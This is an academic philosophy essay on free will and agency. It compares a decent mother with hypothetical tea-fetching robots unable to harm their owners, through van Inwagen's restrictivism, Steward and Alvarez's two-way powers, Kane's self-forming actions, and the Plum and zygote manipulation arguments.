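Van Inwagen came to his further conclusion through a puzzle about psychological laws. Suppose it is a law that nobody who had a certain moral training in childhood ever spreads lies about colleagues to get ahead. If these people are able to spread lies, why do none of them ever do it? He first answered that they see the point of not lying, but later decided that this was too easy. He recalls coming to think that someone who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another is not able to do the other. He then took the slightly stronger view that the same is true when there are reasons on both sides but one side clearly and decisively outweighs the other.

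He argues for this with a version of Beta that concerns one agent at one moment. If the agent now has no choice about p, and now has no choice about whether q is true if p is, then she now has no choice about q. The argument applies to a decent mother alone with her child in much the same way as to the unwilling robot in front of its owner's arm.

| | The mother | The unwilling robot |
|---|---|---|
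| Premise about attitude | She regards breaking her child's arm as indefensible, and she now has no choice about whether she does. | It ranks breaking its owner's arm below every other option, and it now has no choice about whether it does. |
| Premise linking attitude to action | If she regards it as indefensible, she is not going to do it, and she now has no choice about that. | If it ranks this option last, it is not going to take it, and it now has no choice about that. |
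| Conclusion | She is not going to break the arm, and she now has no choice about it. | It is not going to break the arm, and it now has no choice about it. |

In *The scope of free will*, Speaks (2009) considers the linking premise the most contentious. Van Inwagen defends it by describing the agent more fully, as someone who regards the act as indefensible, has no desire to do it, sees no objection to leaving it undone, and cannot learn anything else that matters. He thinks it is a necessary truth that such a person will not do it, and nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. The linking premise is easier to accept for the robot, which always takes the option it ranks first, because we would call it a malfunction if the robot shoved its owner while ranking the shove last.

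The robot may have no moral views and so be unable to regard anything as indefensible. But van Inwagen gives a parallel argument that nobody is able to do what she very much wants not to do and has no desire to do. He gives another for cases where the choice is obvious, such as answering a ringing telephone without stopping to think. He thinks these cases include most of what people do, and that a person is able to do otherwise only when it isn't clear to her what to do, because the options are equally attractive, or duty conflicts with inclination, or she has to choose between values that are hard to compare.

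Fischer and Ravizza call this view restrictivism. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked van Inwagen for a "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", because he thought a view with this consequence must be false. Libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe people have free will, had more reason to worry. McCann (1997), in *On When the Will is Free*, calls the result disheartening, because common sense holds that most of our choices are free, and tries to show that libertarians can avoid it.

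The argument does not assume determinism, so adding a random number generator to break ties between equally good routes would not make the unwilling robot able to break the arm. The unaware robot also has no desire to do harm, so it is just as unable to break the arm. The argument does not apply to the blocked robot, which wants to push through.

### Whether an agent can summon a missing desire

Fischer and Ravizza point out that an incompatibilist could argue without Beta, by claiming directly that nobody is able to do a thing if, were she to do it, the past or the laws of nature would have been different. But she may still be committed to van Inwagen's conclusion. If every action requires an earlier desire, then a mother who had no desire to hurt her child a moment ago could hurt him now only if the past had been different. By the incompatibilist's principle, the mother is not able to hurt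 him now. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, still defends the underlying idea that we are free only to add to the past we have been given.

Fischer and Ravizza have another reply, which accepts both Beta and the claim that nobody can perform an action without having any desire to perform it. They argue that someone who lacks such a desire may still be able to perform the action, because she may be able to acquire the desire in time. Similarly, a man who is sitting can still get up, even though nobody can sit and stand at once.

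In one of van Inwagen's examples, Nightingale is anxiously waiting for a phone call and has no desire to let the phone ring. Fischer and Ravizza suggest that he could start to wonder whether he is free to let it ring, and might then want to wait for five rings to prove that he can. If he can form this desire and try to act on it, and would succeed if he tried, they think he is able to let the phone ring even if the thought never occurs to him.

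If the unwilling robot had a goal of testing its own freedom, it could likewise take the longer route with the tea on a day when the doorway was clear. But that goal would not lead it to shove its owner, because it ranks harming him below every other outcome, including never finding out whether it is free.

It is less clear that a person's moral views limit her in this way. Fischer and Ravizza give the example of Augustine, who wrote that as a boy he stole pears because it was wrong to steal them. Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, kills a pawnbroker partly to find out whether he dares to. Both regard their acts as indefensible, and this is part of the attraction. Van Inwagen could reply that his argument concerns people who have no desire to do the indefensible thing, whereas Augustine and Raskolnikov had one. Still, the examples show that people can come to want to do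 something they think is indefensible.

Fischer and Ravizza concede that some acts are "unwillable" for a particular person, who cannot bring herself to choose them. Dennett had said that he could not torture innocent people for a small sum of money, and they accept that this may be true. They deny only that every act a person considers indefensible is unwillable for her. For example, a decent mother might be able to slander a colleague but unable to break her child's arm.

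Van Inwagen answered them in 1994. Vander Laan reports him as arguing that a person who now has no desire to do something is able to do it only if there is a motive she could come to have and she is able to get to it from her present state of mind. Van Inwagen judged that in his own life such a motive had very rarely been nearby. Fischer and Ravizza replied that a motive does not have to be nearby. Even an unmusical person who dislikes Scottish music, they say, has the power to take up the bagpipes. Vander Laan agrees with them that the distance doesn't matter. He thinks the question is whether the person is able to summon the motive, and he argues that she usually isn't.

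### A regress of desires

Vander Laan's argument relies on the principle that action requires desire. In the example, Peter is alone at his desk when the phone rings, and he answers it without any desire to let it ring. Letting it ring would have required such a desire, so he was free to let it ring only if he was free to produce that desire in time. But producing a desire freely is itself an action, so Peter could do it only if he wanted to produce the desire or was free to produce that want as well. People hardly ever want to give themselves a desire to ignore the phone, so Peter would usually have to produce this want too, which would require another, and so on without end.

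Vander Laan gives three reasons why Peter could not complete the series. The desires would soon become too complicated for him to have, and Vander Laan doubts that anyone has ever had even a fifth-order desire. He would also need infinitely many of them. And each desire would have to come before the one it produces, so if every step takes at least some minimum time, he would never finish.

Vander Laan concludes that if incompatibilism is true and action requires desire, people are free only when they already have a desire to do something else, or a desire to have such a desire. Van Inwagen had estimated that most people are free about three times a week. Vander Laan does not insist on a figure that low. Even if people were free 32 times a day, for less than a minute each time, they would be free for under four per cent of a 16-hour waking day.

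The robot gets stuck sooner than Peter, and for a different reason. Suppose its makers gave it a command that would add a desire to shove people. It would use the command only if it ranked this above its other options. It can predict that the desire would lead it to break its owner's arm, so its concern for him makes it rank the command last, just as it ranks the shove last. The same concern would count against a second command that made it want to use the first, and against every further step. The robot might be able to represent a fifth-order desire more easily than Peter can, but this would not help.

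One weakness in the argument is that people can produce a desire without setting out to. When Nightingale wonders about free will, he comes to want to let the phone ring. On Vander Laan's own view, wanting to turn left can count as wanting not to turn right. Likewise, if Nightingale wants to think about free will, he wants to do something that would in fact give him a desire to let the phone ring. The regress then ends after one step. This may not make freedom common, because he still has to want to think about free will when the phone rings.

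A mother could acquire a desire to hurt her child in a similarly indirect way. She might start drinking because she enjoys the company, and over several years become someone who hits him. But she could not acquire that desire this afternoon, and van Inwagen's argument is only about what she is able to do now. The unwilling robot could never acquire a desire to harm its owner, because nothing it does can weaken its concern for that person.

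Vander Laan thinks his opponents would do better to say that people nearly always have some weak desire to do otherwise, and may be able to strengthen it. This seems true of the unwilling robot. It wants to bring the tea quickly, and shoving its owner aside would be quicker, so in a thin sense it has a desire to shove him. If so, the principle that action requires desire would not imply that the robot is unable to shove him.

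To restore the argument, Vander Laan considers a stronger principle, that nobody performs an action unless she wants to perform it more than she wants to do anything that would prevent it. He admits that this may be too simple for people, because someone can perhaps do her duty by keeping her attention on it, even when her desire to do it is weaker than her other inclinations. But the principle holds for the robot, which by design acts on whatever it ranks highest. The argument is therefore more secure for the robot than for the mother, at least if she sometimes feels a flash of anger that she could dwell on.

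*Are We Rarely Free?* (2002) rejects both general ways to argue that free choice is rare. One is to show that people are usually in situations where they are not free, and the other is to show that situations where they seem free are uncommon. Fischer and Ravizza also suspect that conflicts between desires, or between desire and duty, are at least as common as cases without conflict. They may well be right, since many people are torn about something for much of the day. But this would not affect what the argument implies about the mother or the robot, because even if the mother were torn over many other things, she would not be torn over whether to break her child's arm.

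### Whether an ability disappears with the desire

Many people would say that van Inwagen has misdescribed these cases. *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a woman who considers pressing a button but doesn't, because she has no desire to. Asked whether she was able to press it, she says that of course she was, and that if she had pressed it, she would have wanted to just beforehand. The reviewer finds it plausible that lacking the desire to do something does not always mean lacking the ability. If that is right, the woman was able to press the button, even though the recent past would have been slightly different if she had.

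This supports David Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument. Lewis distinguished the ability to change the past or break a law of nature from the ability to do something that one would have done only if the past or the laws had been slightly different. Nobody can change what she wanted a moment ago, but the woman with the button doesn't need that power. She needs only the ability to do something she would have done if she had wanted to. Lewis thought that agents in a deterministic world also need only this kind of ability.

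The example of the woman and the button is persuasive partly because a passing whim would have been enough to make her press it. The unwilling robot would have shoved its owner only if its ranking, and the factory design that produced that ranking, had been different. Most of us would be less confident in saying that "of course" the robot was able to shove him. The mother is more like the robot, because no passing whim would make her break her child's arm. She would have to have been a different kind of person for years.

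Susan Wolf uses a similar case to question whether such an ability is worth having. She asks what it would mean for a father to be able to stand and watch a building burn down with his son inside. One might think he would have to be insane even to be able to do this. Fischer and Ravizza object that someone can have an ability without being the kind of person who would use it. A man is not a coward just because he is able to run away in battle. They imagine a magic ring that lets its wearer choose any option, however bad. The wearer would still hear her conscience and see which option was best, so putting on the ring would not make her insane.

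A robot with such a ring would be able to choose the shove but might never choose it. But neither the mother nor the unwilling robot has a ring, and Fischer and Ravizza accept that most people would find it unthinkable to let their children burn. They disagree with Wolf mainly about lesser wrongs, such as punching an agreeable neighbour. So even van Inwagen's critics can allow that a decent mother is unable to break her child's arm. They would say she is unable because the act is unthinkable for her, while van Inwagen would say it is because she has no desire to do it and sees every reason not to. Both explanations also fit the unwilling robot.

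A compatibilist who thinks that abilities survive a lack of desire will probably say instead that the mother and the robot are both able to do harm. It is hard to find a principle about desire that separates the two cases, so the robot's lack of desire to harm its owner cannot show that it is less of an agent than a good parent. The robot's restraint covers more than the mother's. She might grip her child's wrist too hard when she is angry, while the robot could not choose to give its owner even a bruise. But this is a difference in how much they are unable to do, and few people would rate the mother's agency more highly because she might bruise her child.

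### Tracing an inability back to earlier choices

The mother and the robot may still differ in how they became unable to do harm. Van Inwagen needs some account of this kind because he thinks that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise and that people rarely have that ability, but he does not want to conclude that people are rarely responsible.

Van Inwagen compares two drivers who each hit a pedestrian. One is sober and alert, but nobody could have reacted in time. The other is drunk, which has slowed his reactions. Neither is able to avoid the pedestrian once he sees him, but the drunk driver was able to avoid getting drunk, so we hold only him responsible. Van Inwagen also describes a middle-aged politician who has become so corrupt that he is unable to refuse a bribe when he thinks nobody will find out. He takes one from a slumlord, and four children die in a fire in a building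 that did not meet the safety code. Van Inwagen argues that the politician is responsible for their deaths because his corruption grew out of free choices he made as a young man.

A good character could have a similar history. A mother with a violent temper might have spent years learning to leave the room when she was angry, until hitting her child became unthinkable. She was once able to become a different sort of parent, and her inability to hurt her child is partly the result of her own efforts. The unwilling robot was built unable to choose harm, and it has never been able to make itself otherwise.

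Fischer and Ravizza doubt that most of a person's character comes from choices like these. They imagine Betty, who grew up in a small town and absorbed a mild patriotism without thinking about it. It has never conflicted with anything else she wanted. On her first trip abroad, a foreign agent mistakes her for a soldier with secrets and asks her to betray her country. She refuses almost without thinking. According to van Inwagen, she was not able to do otherwise, and her refusal does not trace back to any earlier free choice. It seems to follow that she is not responsible for not betraying her country, which Fischer and Ravizza find unacceptable. Van Inwagen could reply that her patriotism must have come from many small conflicts that she has forgotten, but that would mean such conflicts are common, and therefore that free choice is common too.

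Many good parents are like Betty. They never had to decide whether to be the kind of person who injures a child, because they had gentle parents and loved their own children from the start. If tracing is what distinguishes a human from the robot, it distinguishes a mother who overcame her temper but not one who never had a temper. It would be strange to conclude that the second mother deserves no more credit for her gentleness than the robot does, and that only people with a violent streak can earn credit for being gentle.

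*Restrictivism is a Covert compatibilism* makes a more general objection, aimed mainly at Robert Kane's version of the view. Libertarians who say that free choice is rare but responsibility is common end up holding people responsible for actions that meet only a compatibilist's conditions. If we credit the gentle mother because she cares about her child and acts for good reasons, we are using a compatibilist standard, and it doesn't matter whether she ever chose to be gentle. A robot might also meet that standard.

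Van Inwagen can partly answer the example of Betty, because his rule is about blame and nobody wants to blame her for refusing. A better test would be a woman who had absorbed a mild contempt for foreigners just as thoughtlessly and insulted one without hesitation. Many people would blame her, but probably less than if she had chosen the attitude. Tracing is more plausible as an account of blame than of credit.

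In 2025, van Inwagen put the matter entirely in terms of fault and advised philosophers to stop using the phrase "free will". He imagines that Henry promises to feed his cat, goes to Camp David instead, and lets the cat starve. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done but didn't. If he should have fed the cat, "You should feed the cat" would have been the right advice to give him, but that advice would make no sense if he was unable to feed it. So something can be a person's fault only if he was able to act otherwise, although he may have had that ability only long before, perhaps in a series of choices he made as an adolescent.

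Van Inwagen thinks this argument survives examples like Frankfurt's. Suppose a neurosurgeon was ready to make Henry go to Camp David if Henry decided to stay at home, but never had to intervene. An adviser who knew this could not rightly tell Henry to stay and feed the cat. That may be so, but Henry, like Frankfurt's Jones, acted for his own reasons, and the cat's death still seems to be his fault.

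If the argument is sound, blame requires more than a past ability to do something else. The robot's ability to bring coffee instead of tea would not make it to blame for an injury, because bringing coffee was not what it should have done. Suppose again that the owner attacks a child and the unwilling robot stands by, because it could stop him only by breaking his arm. The robot cannot choose to do this and was never able to become a robot that could, so on van Inwagen's account the child's injuries are not its fault. If a man stands by because a lifetime of avoiding trouble has left him unable to step in, he could still be at fault, since he was once able to live differently. The engineers could also be at fault, because they were able to give the robot a different goal.

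## The view that action itself requires the power to refrain

Van Inwagen thinks that Nightingale was not able to let the phone ring, but he takes it for granted that Nightingale answered it. Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez defend the view that a movement counts as an action only if its agent could have refrained from it. If they are right, Nightingale could not have answered the phone unless he was able not to. Likewise, if the unwilling robot could not have done anything except go round by the hall, it may not have acted at all.

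### Powers that can go unused

When oxygen and water meet iron, the iron rusts. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, things like oxygen and water manifest their powers but cannot exert them, because they cannot avoid using them. Philosophers call these one-way powers, and people have some too. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, gives the example of hearing. If a sound is loud enough and a person's ears work, she hears it whether she chooses to or not. By contrast, someone who knows how to cook an omelette, and has eggs, a pan and free hands, can cook one or not, so this is a two-way power.

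Alvarez doesn't think a two-way power is just a pair of one-way powers, because both would then operate at once, as in Aristotle's puzzle about the doctor. She also allows that people do some things over which they had no two-way power. For example, a woman who presses a button without knowing that this will start a war could not have chosen to start one that way. She still starts the war, because she does so by pressing the button, and she could have refrained from pressing it.

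Steward explains the same idea in terms of settling. An agent settles something by making it go one way at a moment when it could still have gone another, even given everything that had happened before. In 2019 Kim Frost objected that the notion of a two-way power is incoherent. If one description covers everything a two-way power does, it is really a one-way power, and if no description does, it is really two powers. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, replies that the two ways are ways events may go, not ways of using the power. The power to sing is exercised only in singing, but it is two-way because a person with the chance to sing may stay silent.

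### Why fixed rules would leave the robot with nothing to do

If determinism is true, the past has already settled everything. Steward (2009), in *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, infers that nothing would then be left for anyone to settle, so there would be no actions and no agents. She calls this view Agency Incompatibilism and developed it at length in her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. According to Clarke's summary of the book in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, the view applies to cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms as well as people, and to absent-mindedly scratching one's head as well as making a decision.

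A robot that runs on fixed rules has this problem even if the rest of the universe is not deterministic. Engineers design digital circuits so that small physical fluctuations make no difference. The robot's software, memory and sensor readings together determine its next movement. Steward points out that a person and a printer can both eat a piece of paper, but she doubts that they have the same power. She would probably say something similar about a person and a robot that both carry tea.

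This verdict applies to all three robots, both when they fetch the tea and when they spare the arm. On this view, the unwilling robot doesn't refrain from harm any more than the blocked robot does, and a spider would be more of an agent than either. List would object that fixed rules in the circuits can leave options open at the level of goals and beliefs, and Alvarez mentions his view as an attempt to fit real two-way powers into a deterministic world. But List's argument works best when the robot's goals don't settle what it does, and they do settle it when an arm lies across the doorway.

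### Acts that someone would never choose

Steward denies that her view requires a decent mother to be able to break her child's arm in order to act when she steps round him. She imagines Joe, who is deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, her flat is nicer, living together would be cheaper, he hates being alone, and he can't think of any reason against it. He decides to move in. Many libertarians think that, if he decided freely, he could have decided against it at that moment. Steward thinks that deciding against it without a reason, desire or even whim would be more like an alien force taking over than a choice of Joe's, and that nobody should want freedom to depend on the possibility of that.

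In her view, Joe needs only the power not to have made this decision at that moment. He could have thought a little longer, or waited to talk to a friend, even if he was always going to say yes in the end. People's motives may settle whether they do something but leave when and how up to them. When the mother steps round her child, she is acting because she could have paused or taken a wider path, even though she would never have hurt him.

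On this account, a robot unable to choose harm, such as shoving its owner, would still be an agent if it had the same latitude as the mother over when it set off and how it moved. The unwilling robot is not an agent, because its rules settle those details too. Steward accepts that Joe could have decided not to move in, but only in a sense that compatibilists already offer, such as that he would have decided that if he had wanted to. In that sense the robot could also have broken the arm, but this would not make it an agent.

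Alvarez wants a stronger sense of "could" that does not depend on conditions outside the agent's control, and she applies it more widely. She thinks people often say "cannot" when they mean an option is unacceptable. A relative who says she can't put you up for the night is usually able to, and Luther was able to recant. Even a mother who rushes into a burning house to save her children could have stayed outside. If someone had told her that going in would make the children more likely to die, she would have stayed out, and Alvarez takes this to show that she was already able to stay outside and lacked only a motive.

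The unwilling robot seems to pass the same test. It would push through if someone convinced it that the arm across the doorway was a rubber prop, so it apparently has the ability and lacks only a motive. "Could but never would" would then describe it exactly. But a thermostat would also behave differently with different information, and nobody thinks this gives it a two-way power. Alvarez's test can show that the mother's motives controlled her legs, but not that, with the motives she had, it was up to her what she did. Alvarez relies on the idea that a rational agent chooses, and she limits her account to human beings.

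Alvarez has another argument that works less well for machines. People describe some desires as irresistible, but our only measure of how much people can resist is whether they do. She therefore prefers to say that an addict finds it immensely hard to refrain, not that he is unable to. Engineers do have an independent measure for the robot, because they can read its ranking and work out that no saving of time, however large, would outweigh an injury to its owner's arm. This makes it harder to insist that the robot merely finds the shove very unappealing, rather than being unable to do it.

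Alvarez accepts that if someone really is unable to do something, not doing it is not an exercise of agency, just as someone who never learned Dutch does not exercise her agency by not speaking it. This fits the unaware robot well. The unwilling robot may have a better claim to agency, based on John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room to talk to a friend, not knowing that the door is locked. Alvarez holds that the man could not have left but could have chosen to, perhaps by trying the handle, so his agency lies in choosing to stay. If the makers add a cut-off device to the unwilling robot as a precaution, the device is like the locked door. But the robot's goals also keep it from trying to harm its owner, which would be its equivalent of trying the handle.

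### Whether people would still act in a deterministic world

Steward uses her view to answer Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones's body would move but Jones would not be acting, so he could have avoided the action he actually performed. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* (2022), she also argues that being the source of an action already includes having some leeway over it.

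In *Agency without Avoidability*, Shabo replies that this answer creates a dilemma for incompatibilists. If people can avoid actions that earlier causes determine, then determinism does not remove the alternatives that responsibility is supposed to require, and the usual argument for incompatibilism fails. If people cannot avoid them, then on the view that every action is avoidable, determinism implies that nobody has ever done anything. Alvarez can accept the first result because she is not defending incompatibilism. Steward accepts the second, which Shabo considers absurd.

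His reason is that a movement seems to be an action because of its connection with what the agent believes, wants and intends. When a man's finger squeezes a trigger because he wants the gun to fire, it is hard to see why that connection's being deterministic should matter. Even if we say that he had to do it, he still did it. Shabo adds that anyone who refuses to call this an action should say whether it is at least voluntary and intentional behaviour. If it is, we can ask whether people are responsible for it without deciding whether to call it an action.

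Steward can reply that since people obviously act, determinism must be false. But this would settle a question about physics without any experiments, which Alvarez notes many people will find hard to accept. Shabo's position seems stronger, because if physicists announced that the universe is deterministic, few of us would conclude that nobody had ever acted.

Shabo's argument does not establish that the robot makes tea, because it depends on beliefs and desires that produce the movement, and on our confidence that people act no matter what physicists discover. We have no such confidence about robots. But if the owner would still be an agent in a deterministic world, following fixed rules is not enough to show that a robot isn't an agent.

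### Whether Aristotle recognised such a power

Steward and Alvarez both trace their view to Aristotle, who says that a doctor can use the same knowledge to heal or to harm. Alvarez cites his remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that whenever we have the power to do something, we also have the power to leave it undone. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, replies that the Greek phrase often translated as "in our power" means "up to us" and has no connection with Aristotle's word for a causal power. In that passage, Aristotle is arguing that vice is up to us if virtue is. His argument needs only the claim that people, and not nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of what they do and leave undone.

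Steward relies on the passage of the *Metaphysics* in which desire determines what a rational power produces. Because the passage refers to what "the animal" desires, she suggests that Aristotle had in mind a power that other animals share. Campbell points out that the translator supplied the word "animal". The Greek verb has no stated subject, and the next sentence shows that Aristotle means someone with a rational skill. Campbell also doubts that even medicine is strictly a power to do two things. He thinks medicine is knowledge that lets a doctor think about either health or disease, and that bringing about either one also requires a desire.

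Other scholars agree that the modern view is not Aristotle's. Grgić argues that when Aristotle calls the use of a skill up to us, he does not mean that other courses of action are open. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue on two-way powers, Frost now concludes that Aristotle's account of such powers has little to do with freedom. If these critics are right, the unwilling robot has much the same structure as Aristotle's doctor. Each has knowledge that could serve opposite purposes, and goals that determine which one it serves. That structure does not require the goals to leave more than one action open.

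The *Introduction* traces the idea of the will as a two-way power to the Stoics and Augustine. Medieval philosophers disagreed about whether the will has to follow a person's final judgement. Suppose Peter concludes, out of fear, that it is best to deny Christ. Intellectualists thought that he must then choose to deny Christ, while voluntarists such as Duns Scotus thought that he could still refuse. The unwilling robot always does what it ranks first, as intellectualists thought people do, so it has no will in Scotus's sense.

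### Choices that set the will

Robert Kane requires real alternatives only at certain points in a life. Sekatskaya notes that he is one of the incompatibilists who think free agents must both have alternatives and be the source of what they do. On Kane's account, a person's will is already set most of the time. She knows what she wants and acts on it, as Luther did, and she can be acting freely even if she could not have done anything else. But she must have helped form that will through earlier choices that nothing had settled in advance, which Kane calls self-forming actions.

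They occur when someone is torn. In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for her career. She has her own reasons for each, and her past does not determine which she will choose. By choosing, she makes one set of reasons the one she wants to act on more. Over the years, choices like this make her a more compassionate or more ambitious person.

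The unwilling robot would like to save a minute, but it is not torn when it sees the arm, because its makers decided long ago that avoiding a broken bone matters far more than saving a minute. When it goes round by the hall, it expresses a will that its makers set without its involvement.

The robot might still make self-forming choices about other things. Suppose its makers fixed only its concern for its owner and let the robot decide how much to care about punctuality and tidiness. While bringing the tea, it comes across a spill and has equally strong reasons to mop it up and to keep going. It fetches a mop, and from then on gives tidiness slightly more weight. If nothing had determined this outcome, the choice would have the basic structure of a self-forming action. After many such choices, the robot might have partly shaped its own character, but its concern for its owner would have affected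 that process only by limiting what it could choose.

### Whether a random number generator would help

Software with fixed rules would determine what the robot does about the spill. Engineers could change that by adding a number generator driven by radioactive decay, which physicists generally believe to be random, and using its output to make the choice when the robot's reasons are evenly balanced.

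Steward once held that radium has a two-way power, to emit a particle at a given moment or not, but she withdrew this in 2020. We can make water dissolve salt now by adding salt, but we can't make radium emit a particle now, and nothing about the radium at this moment explains why it does. The emission therefore happens to the radium by chance and is not an exercise of a power. Steward now thinks that only living things have two-way powers. If a robot's moment of departure depended on radium, when it left would be open, as it is for Joe, but the robot would not be settling anything.

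Her defence of Joe makes this harder to maintain than it looks. She argues that it would not have been a fluke if he had not decided at that moment, because people need no special reason for not acting just yet. The same is true of a robot that waits by the door for another second. The remaining difference is that Joe has a power over when he decides. She denies the robot a similar power because life may have brought a new kind of power into the world. She presents this as an idea worth exploring, and so far it is little more than that.

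The older objection to putting chance into decisions is that it gives an agent luck rather than control. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo illustrates it with Clara, who can accept a bet by turning a key. The key starts a machine that lights up red or white at random, so it is up to her whether a light comes on, but not which colour it is. Without her knowledge, scientists have also put a device in her head that can scramble her deliberation, making her equally likely to turn the key or leave it. If the device switches on, her choice seems no more up to her than the colour of the light. Now suppose the device stays off, but her own deliberation gives the same even odds. Shabo asks what makes this choice any more up to her, since nothing about her beforehand would have been different if she had chosen the other way.

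He draws on a thought experiment of van Inwagen's, in which we roll the world back to just before a choice and let it run again several hundred times. If Clara turns the key in about half the replays, chance seems to have decided. Engineers could do something like this with the robot. If they ran a thousand copies of it from the moment it reached the spill, with the generator on, about half would fetch the mop. The robot in the kitchen would seem to be just one more run. Van Inwagen still thinks that we have free will, but he considers it a mystery how we could.

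Kane replies that chance does not remove control when it interferes with something an agent is trying to do. Suppose a man brings his arm down on his wife's glass table, meaning to smash it, and chance events in his nerves leave it undetermined whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it. Kane thinks the businesswoman is making two efforts at once, one to stop and one to go on, and that each hinders the other. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

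This is a good answer to the charge that her choice would be an accident, but a less convincing answer to the question about Clara. As Shabo observes, making a choice does not show that it was up to the person which choice she made. The businesswoman would own either outcome, but it is still unclear what gives her control over which one occurs.

Even if Kane is right, a generator that breaks ties would not be enough, because the robot at the spill is not struggling to do two things. It would need something like two planning processes with different goals, each adding noise to the other. For the robot to make a self-forming choice about its owner's arm, one of those processes would have to be trying to push through the doorway, with a real chance of succeeding. No maker who promised a harmless robot could allow that in a kitchen. The makers could, however, let robots face such choices in a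 simulator and sell only those that had come to care about people and could no longer stop caring. If machines can make efforts in Kane's sense, those robots would have helped to form the concern that keeps their owners safe.

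## Whether desires installed by a maker can be the machine's own

Few makers would raise robots in a simulator and wait to see which came to care about people, because it would be easier to give the unwilling robot its concern for its owner in the factory, by programming or training. But then the concern may not be the robot's own. On Knowles's account, the robot has a real alternative only if its concern belongs to its will and is not more like an implant. Fischer and Ravizza hold an agent responsible only for what comes from a process of its own.

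Philosophers have mostly approached this problem by imagining people whose desires somebody else has secretly arranged. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, quotes Richard Taylor's 1963 example of a physiologist who wires a man to an instrument whose buttons make him want to raise his hand, kick, or squeeze the trigger of a rifle. Nothing stops the man from doing what he wants, so classical compatibilists would have to call him free, but Taylor calls him a puppet. McKenna thinks the dispute over free will now largely depends on arguments of this kind, at least for philosophers who care more about the source of an action than about alternatives to it.

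### Professor Plum and Ernie

The best-known of these arguments is Derk Pereboom's, which he first published in 1995. In each of its four cases, Professor Plum reasons selfishly, decides to kill Ms White and does so. Mickelson (2017) explains in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* that Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum meets every condition for free action that compatibilists had proposed. Plum wants to be moved by the desires that move him, none of them is irresistible, and he can adjust his conduct to moral reasons. The cases differ only in where his selfish reasoning comes from.

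| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A comparable robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides | An engineer strengthens the robot's concern for its owner by radio as it reaches the doorway |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, then left him alone | The makers gave the robot its concern in the factory, then left it alone |
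| 3 | The people who raised him trained him to reason this way | Trainers spent months teaching the robot to keep its owner unhurt |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him this way | None, because every robot has a maker |

Plum does not seem responsible for the killing in Case 1. Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that no one in a deterministic world is. He thinks the best explanation for all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He doesn't think other people's involvement is the problem, because Plum seems no more responsible if a machine spontaneously produces the same states in him.

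Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, begins with something closer to Case 2. Diana is a goddess who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, well informed and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over, judges that it would be best to do what Diana had planned, and does it. Mele's argument runs roughly as follows:

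1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible.
2. There is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise and therefore about the conclusion.

The unwilling robot can take the place of Ernie, or of Plum in Case 2. Its makers know much less than Diana and planned a whole pattern of conduct rather than a single act, but they too arranged in advance what their creation would decide. If no designed agent is free, the robot is not free when it goes round by the hall. However, anyone who reaches this verdict through either argument must say the same about an ordinary person in a deterministic world, because both arguments depend on the claim that design makes no relevant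 difference. Neither argument can therefore show that the robot is less free than its owner would be in such a world, and to show that, one would have to find a relevant difference that is missing from both.

Adding chance may not distinguish the owner from the robot. Mickelson describes a variation by Mele in which Plum's program has a tiny chance of incapacitating him every few seconds, though it never does. This hardly seems to make him responsible. Mickelson and Neil Levy have proposed that the real threat in such cases is constitutive luck, or luck in the traits that make someone the kind of person she is. Neither the owner nor the robot chose their first traits, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

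### Accepting that a designed agent can be free

McKenna gives what he calls a hard-line reply, which accepts that the four cases are alike but holds that Plum is responsible in all of them. Pereboom starts with Case 1, where he judges that Plum is not responsible, and extends that verdict to Case 4. A compatibilist can instead start with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man who meets all the usual conditions for responsibility, and extend the verdict that he is responsible back to Case 1.

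Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, does the same for Ernie. In his version, John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and Ernie is born in the usual way. Their wish not to have a child surely has no bearing on whether he is responsible for what he does at thirty. Nor would it matter if they had wanted a child, or had somehow intended him to perform a particular act at that age. Fischer then replaces the couple with Diana and sees no reason why her intentions should matter either. He calls the result a stalemate, because the answer depends on which story we consider first, and the argument gives no reason to start with either one.

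No robot is created as casually as Fischer's Ernie, but a factory accident might give one a goal that nobody planned. Suppose a corrupted file gives one robot a strong concern for its owner, and the makers deliberately give another robot the same concern. It would be strange if the first robot's concern were its own and the second's were not. This supports Fischer's view that the intention behind a design is irrelevant. However, someone who doubts that machines can own their goals could still deny that either robot's concern is its own.

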